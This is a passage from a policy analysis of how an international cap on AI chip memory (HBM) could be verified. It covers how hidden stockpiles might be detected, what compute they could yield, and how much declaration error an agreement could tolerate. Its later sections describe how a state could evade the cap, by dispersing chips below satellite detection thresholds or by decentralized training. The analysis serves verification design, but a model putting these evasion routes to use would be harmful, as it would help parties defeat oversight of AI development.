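| North Korea | Plutonium, possibly 6 to 13 kg | Samples, then satellite photographs | 2 months |
| SS-23 missiles | 72 missiles | News report, then new governments | About 2 years |
| South Africa | Six dismantled weapons that it did not have to declare | President's announcement | 17 months |
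| Iraq | Biological weapons programme | Import records, then a defector and documents | About 4 years |
| Syria | Chemical munitions | Search and documents after a change of government | More than 12 years |

The table can only include hidden stocks that came to light, so it probably makes detection look easier than it is.

### What traces HBM would leave

Loose HBM would leave almost none of the physical evidence that exposed North Korea. Stored memory leaves no telltale residue in a room, and a storeroom with 400,000 stacks looks the same from above as one with none. The closest equivalent to the americium test is the stack's electronic label, which inspectors could read only after getting hold of the stack. If they found an unlisted Samsung stack from 2024 in a chip packaged in 2029, they would know that somebody had left it out of the baseline or brought it in later.

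Supplier records are more promising. The nearest parallel is the Iraqi growth medium, which was sold by foreign companies whose records Iraq could not alter. Samsung's and SK Hynix's shipping records could show that a Chinese declaration was too low by a few million stacks, though probably not by a few thousand. Before negotiations begin, governments should ask the companies to preserve these records, since the shipments are at least two years old and the companies may not keep the details indefinitely.

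Hidden HBM could also be discovered because someone tries to sell it. At Epoch AI's price of $15 per gigabyte, 400,000 old stacks would be worth $96 million, and the current shortage may have raised the price. An employee could steal a few trays, or a bankrupt company's creditors could sell its stock, and a buyer might then report the serial numbers. Such sales are more likely to expose scattered private holdings than a state stockpile, because a government could guard its reserve more carefully than a private trader would.

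A change of government exposed the Syrian munitions and helped to confirm the transfer of the SS-23s, but a verification system cannot depend on that happening. Records and former employees in other countries may partly substitute. Many of the old stacks probably passed through distributors in Hong Kong or elsewhere, and a former employee in South Korea might talk more freely than one in Shenzhen.

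Hidden stacks become easier to find once a party uses them. If 50,000 secret 910Cs each drew 700 watts, as an H100 does, they would need 35 megawatts before cooling. In one data centre, this would be well above the level at which satellites can usually detect a site. The party could instead spread the chips over 50 buildings, each drawing 0.7 megawatts, but then more people would know about them and the chips would be harder to use together. Stacks in storage draw no power, so a party could keep them in one place without exposing them in this way.

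### Error or intent

If inspectors find an unlisted stack, they should not assume that the party was cheating. The IAEA made the same point about North Korea. Mistakes in nuclear declarations are common, and inspectors usually clear them up by looking more closely. They resolved some of North Korea's smaller inconsistencies this way, but not the major ones.

A list of millions of serial numbers would contain errors. Suppose an honest party has mistyped 0.5 percent of them. In 300 random checks, inspectors would still find at least one stack that appears unlisted 78 percent of the time. If the party had made the same errors and also drawn 1 percent of its memory from hidden stock, they would find at least one 99 percent of the time. Finding a single unlisted stack is therefore weak evidence of hidden stock. With 3,000 checks, inspectors would expect about 15 unlisted stacks from the honest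 party and 45 from the party with hidden stock, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Inspectors would learn more from the pattern of the unlisted stacks than from how many there are. A serial number that differs by one digit from a listed one is probably a typing error. Five thousand stacks with consecutive serial numbers in an unlisted building are probably an entire batch that somebody left out. The owner may still have an innocent explanation, such as forgetting a cabinet during an office move, and should be able to support it with purchase records. False labels or a disguised room are much harder to explain innocently.

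Proof that an owner hid memory would not show that its government knew. A Chinese trader might conceal smuggled stacks from Beijing as well as from inspectors. Hyde raised the possibility that Mikhail Gorbachev and his negotiators similarly did not know of the SS-23 transfers. The Soviet Union also had a legal defence, because it had sent the missiles abroad before signing the treaty and the recipients were not parties to it. The United States replied that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith. An HBM agreement could avoid some of this argument by making each government responsible for all the stacks on its territory, whether or not it knew about them.

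Inspectors may not have to prove that an owner left a stack off the list deliberately. The IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance for denying access to information and sites, without requiring proof of how much plutonium it had hidden. The parties to a memory cap could set a deadline of perhaps 14 days for the owner to explain an unlisted stack, produce its records and let inspectors into the place where it had been. An owner that met the deadline could correct the list, up to a limit on the number of stacks added this way. A government's refusal to allow access would itself be a violation.

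## How much computing power a hidden stock could add

Suppose a party leaves one million HBM2E stacks out of its baseline, about 8 percent of the 13 million that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies bought. Those stacks hold 16 million GB, enough for 125,000 Ascend 910Cs if none are lost in packaging, or 87,500 at a packaging yield of 70 percent.

### Converting stacks into H100-equivalents

Published figures for the 910C's computing power differ by about 30 percent. Patel and colleagues credit a CloudMatrix system of 384 chips with 300,000 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. An H100 performs 989 trillion, so each 910C is worth about 0.79 of an H100:

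300,000 ÷ 384 ÷ 989 = 0.79

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a lower figure of 600 trillion, or 0.61 of an H100. Test results in Huawei's *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) imply about 0.76 of an H100 at 8-bit precision.

| Packaging yield | Working 910Cs | H100-equivalents at 0.61 each | H100-equivalents at 0.79 each |
|---|---|---|---|
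| 100% | 125,000 | 76,000 | 99,000 |
| 80% | 100,000 | 61,000 | 79,000 |
| 70% | 87,500 | 53,000 | 69,000 |

The 69,000 figure is the best one to compare with Epoch AI's production estimates, which appear to use the same conversion. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei's Ascend 950s account for about 541,000 of these, which leaves 339,000 for 430,000 910Cs, or 0.79 per 910C.

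The hidden stock would therefore add about 8 percent to Huawei's output for the year. It would equal only 0.3 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia that year. But most of Huawei's 2026 output uses old stacks, smuggled HBM or slower memory. The 240,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make with Chinese HBM amount to only about 121,000 H100-equivalents, and the hidden stock would add 57 percent to that.

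All these figures describe the chips' theoretical performance. In Huawei's test, a 910C running the language model DeepSeek-R1 produced 1,943 tokens (pieces of words) per second, 89 percent of the 2,172 in a published H100 test, although the two tests used different settings. DeepSeek's own tests put the 910C at about 60 percent of an H100 for running models, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*. Training models on Ascend chips is harder than running them. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

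### Logic dies, packaging, power and networking

Assembling 125,000 packages would take 250,000 logic dies, including those lost in failed packages. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese foundry SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, more than Huawei had HBM for. Using the hidden stock would take about a tenth of those dies.

The 910C dies needed to use old HBM2E stacks might be harder to get later. The Ascend 950 uses smaller dies, and its high-bandwidth version cannot take HBM2E. A party that wanted to use its old stacks in 2029 would have to store 910C dies as well, or keep making an outdated design at a foundry that inspectors might be watching.

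Packaging could be quick. Patel and colleagues' estimate of 653,000 910Cs in 2025 is about 54,000 a month, and at that rate Huawei's suppliers could produce 87,500 working chips in seven weeks. If Huawei made only 300,000 that year, as the Bloomberg figures imply, the same number would take three and a half months. A secret plant with a twentieth of the 54,000-a-month capacity would take almost three years. Finding skilled staff would probably not be the obstacle, since Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength and names three companies with long experience of it: JCET, Tongfu and Huatian.

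A CloudMatrix system uses 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, according to Patel and colleagues. If the Nvidia rack draws about 130 kilowatts, each 910C needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the networking equipment. The 87,500 chips would then need about 120 megawatts before cooling. China could easily supply this much power, but satellites can usually find data centres above about 10 megawatts, and a single site housing all the chips would be far larger than that.

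The chips would fill about 228 CloudMatrix systems. Each system has 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back, and 192 general-purpose processors. Together, the systems would need almost 1.6 million transceivers and about 44,000 processors, so inspectors could look for unexplained purchases of these parts too. A party that used the chips in small, separate groups would need much less networking equipment.

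### How long stored stacks stay usable

Nobody appears to have published a test of HBM stacks after long storage. The nearest evidence comes from simpler parts, and most of it is about the metal contacts and moisture rather than the circuits.

In *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*, Smith, Lange and colleagues examined 56 lots of Texas Instruments chips that had spent 10 to 21 years in controlled storage. They soldered a sample from each lot, usually about nine chips, and had no failures. But these were finished chips, not memory stacks, and their contacts were much larger than those on an HBM stack.

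Manufacturers' recommendations are more cautious:

- Micron's *Wafer-Level Packaging and Packaging Materials Composition* (2023) allows up to six months for unpackaged memory wafers, and recommends keeping them in filtered nitrogen.
- Micron's *Moisture Absorption* gives packaged parts 36 months in sealed bags. Micron does not throw away parts that exceed this. It checks them for moisture, bakes them dry if necessary and seals them in new bags.
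- IEC's *Electronic components* (2017), an international standard, covers storage of bare dies, including dies with solder bumps, for more than 12 months.

An HBM stack is somewhere between a bare die and a packaged part, so none of these limits applies to it directly. The limits also reflect how long a manufacturer will guarantee its product, which may be much shorter than how long the product works. Epoch AI assumes in its model that Huawei could still use stacks from 2024 in 2026, but nobody has reported how many had failed by then.

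Even a small failure rate would matter if the packaging plant did not test stacks before mounting them, because one bad stack can spoil a whole chip. If storage ruined 5 percent of the stacks at random, only 66 percent of packages would contain eight good ones:

0.95⁸ = 0.66

After also applying the ordinary 70 percent yield, the million stacks would make about 58,000 working chips instead of 87,500. Testing the stacks first would avoid most of this loss. A party planning to keep a reserve for ten years would have reason to open a few trays each year and check the stacks.

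### Whether old memory loses its value

Old HBM is losing ground quickly to new HBM. Nvidia's Rubin chip has a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, almost seven times that of the 910C. Newer chips also get more computing out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's 2026 chips contain about 1.7 billion GB of HBM:

73 × 240,000 × 96 GB = 1.68 billion GB

At Nvidia's ratio of computing power to memory, 16 million GB would support about 219,000 H100-equivalents. Used in 910Cs, the same memory would support at most 99,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to approach 100 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, and the hidden stock, if used in 910Cs, would equal less than 0.1 percent of that.

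However, a chip still works after a better one is released. Huawei ran DeepSeek-R1 on groups of 256 chips, 160 of which wrote the answers. Each of those 160 wrote 96 answers at once, at about 20 tokens per second per answer. The hidden stock would be enough for 341 such groups, which together could write about 5.2 million answers at once.

The owner could run a model like this without large sites. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which take up 671 GB at 8 bits each. Ten 910Cs have 1,280 GB of memory, exactly the limit Rahman recommends for unregistered clusters. So each group of ten could run its own copy, though probably less efficiently than Huawei's large system.

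Small sites can also train a model together over ordinary internet connections. In the method Rahman studied, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends a compressed summary of its changes. The sites combine the summaries and continue from the result. They exchange so little data that a connection of 100 megabits per second, which many homes have, is enough.

The cost is wasted computing. Rahman estimates the share of useful work, η, by multiplying the losses from different causes:

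η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The four terms cover infrequent exchanges, compression of the summaries, copies drifting apart, and compression of data sent between sites when one copy does not fit at a single site. Drift between copies usually reduces efficiency the most. In one of Rahman's examples, 625 sites with 50 Nvidia A100s each match the training computation of Llama 3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. Only 15 percent of their work is useful, and the run takes about two years.

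A site with 26 910Cs has the same computing power as one of those sites and 83 percent of the memory. By that comparison, about 16,000 910Cs could do a similar run with a somewhat smaller model. Making them at a 70 percent yield would use about 186,000 stacks, less than a fifth of the hidden stock. The 80 GB version of the A100, a 2020 design, also uses HBM2E. Rahman finds that the A100 is often the best choice for evading an agreement because it is cheap and has a lot of memory for its computing power.

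These results are extrapolations. Most of the experiments behind Rahman's model used 16 or fewer copies, and the largest published run trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters. Training on hundreds of sites might work worse than he predicts, or better if the methods improve.

A memory limit makes this kind of evasion harder. Rahman calculates that with a limit of 1,280 GB per site, a model of the same quality would require about five times as many sites, and a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost roughly 50% more. With ten chips per site, the hidden stock would fill 8,750 sites. More sites mean more staff who might report the scheme, but Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective only against private groups and gives them a low rating against a state.

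How fast old memory loses value also depends on the agreement itself. Rahman uses a formula for the longest training run worth doing before a later start on better hardware, with better software and more money, would overtake it:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The terms are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman estimates that T would be about two years under a strict agreement that slowed all three. A hidden stock of HBM2E would then become outdated more slowly, because other chips would not improve as fast.

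### How much error a baseline could tolerate

Suppose the parties can accept hidden memory equal to 5 percent of the cap. If the cap is C gigabytes and each stack holds 16 GB, the largest tolerable number of hidden stacks is:

n = 0.05 × C ÷ 16

The table applies this to two invented caps. The higher one equals about seven months of Nvidia's HBM supply in 2026, and the lower one is enough for about 156,000 910Cs.

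| | Cap of 1 billion GB | Cap of 20 million GB |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden memory the parties could accept | 50 million GB | 1 million GB |
| The same in stacks | 3.1 million | 62,500 |
| Share of the 13 million old stacks | 24% | 0.5% |
| One million hidden stacks as a share of the cap | 1.6% | 80% |

An account of the old purchases that missed 10 percent of them, or 1.3 million stacks, would be good enough under the higher cap, but under the lower cap it would allow China to hold twice as much memory as agreed.

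But the 5 percent has to cover all hidden memory, not just old stacks. Smuggled AI chips may contain another 37 million GB. If the baseline left those out too, the higher cap would leave room for only about 800,000 hidden stacks, fewer than the million in this example.

The United States could instead assume that China has a hidden stock and ask for a lower Chinese cap to compensate. If China had no hidden stock, taking 16 million GB off a cap of 1 billion GB would reduce its allowance by only 1.6%. But the same reduction to a cap of 20 million GB would leave China with 4 million GB, which it would almost certainly refuse.

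An agreement that limits what the parties may train could tolerate much less hidden computing power. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If the owner put all 87,500 chips in one place and used 30 percent of their computing power, it could pass that limit in about 14 hours. It could match the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about 12 days, assuming it solved the software problems that DeepSeek had.

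A party willing to wait six months would need only 274 chips to reach the limit. Making them at a 70 percent yield would take about 3,100 stacks, or 0.02 percent of the old purchases. The finished site would be too small for satellites to pick out. A 1 percent tolerance like the one in the US licence exception would allow about 40 times as many stacks to go missing.
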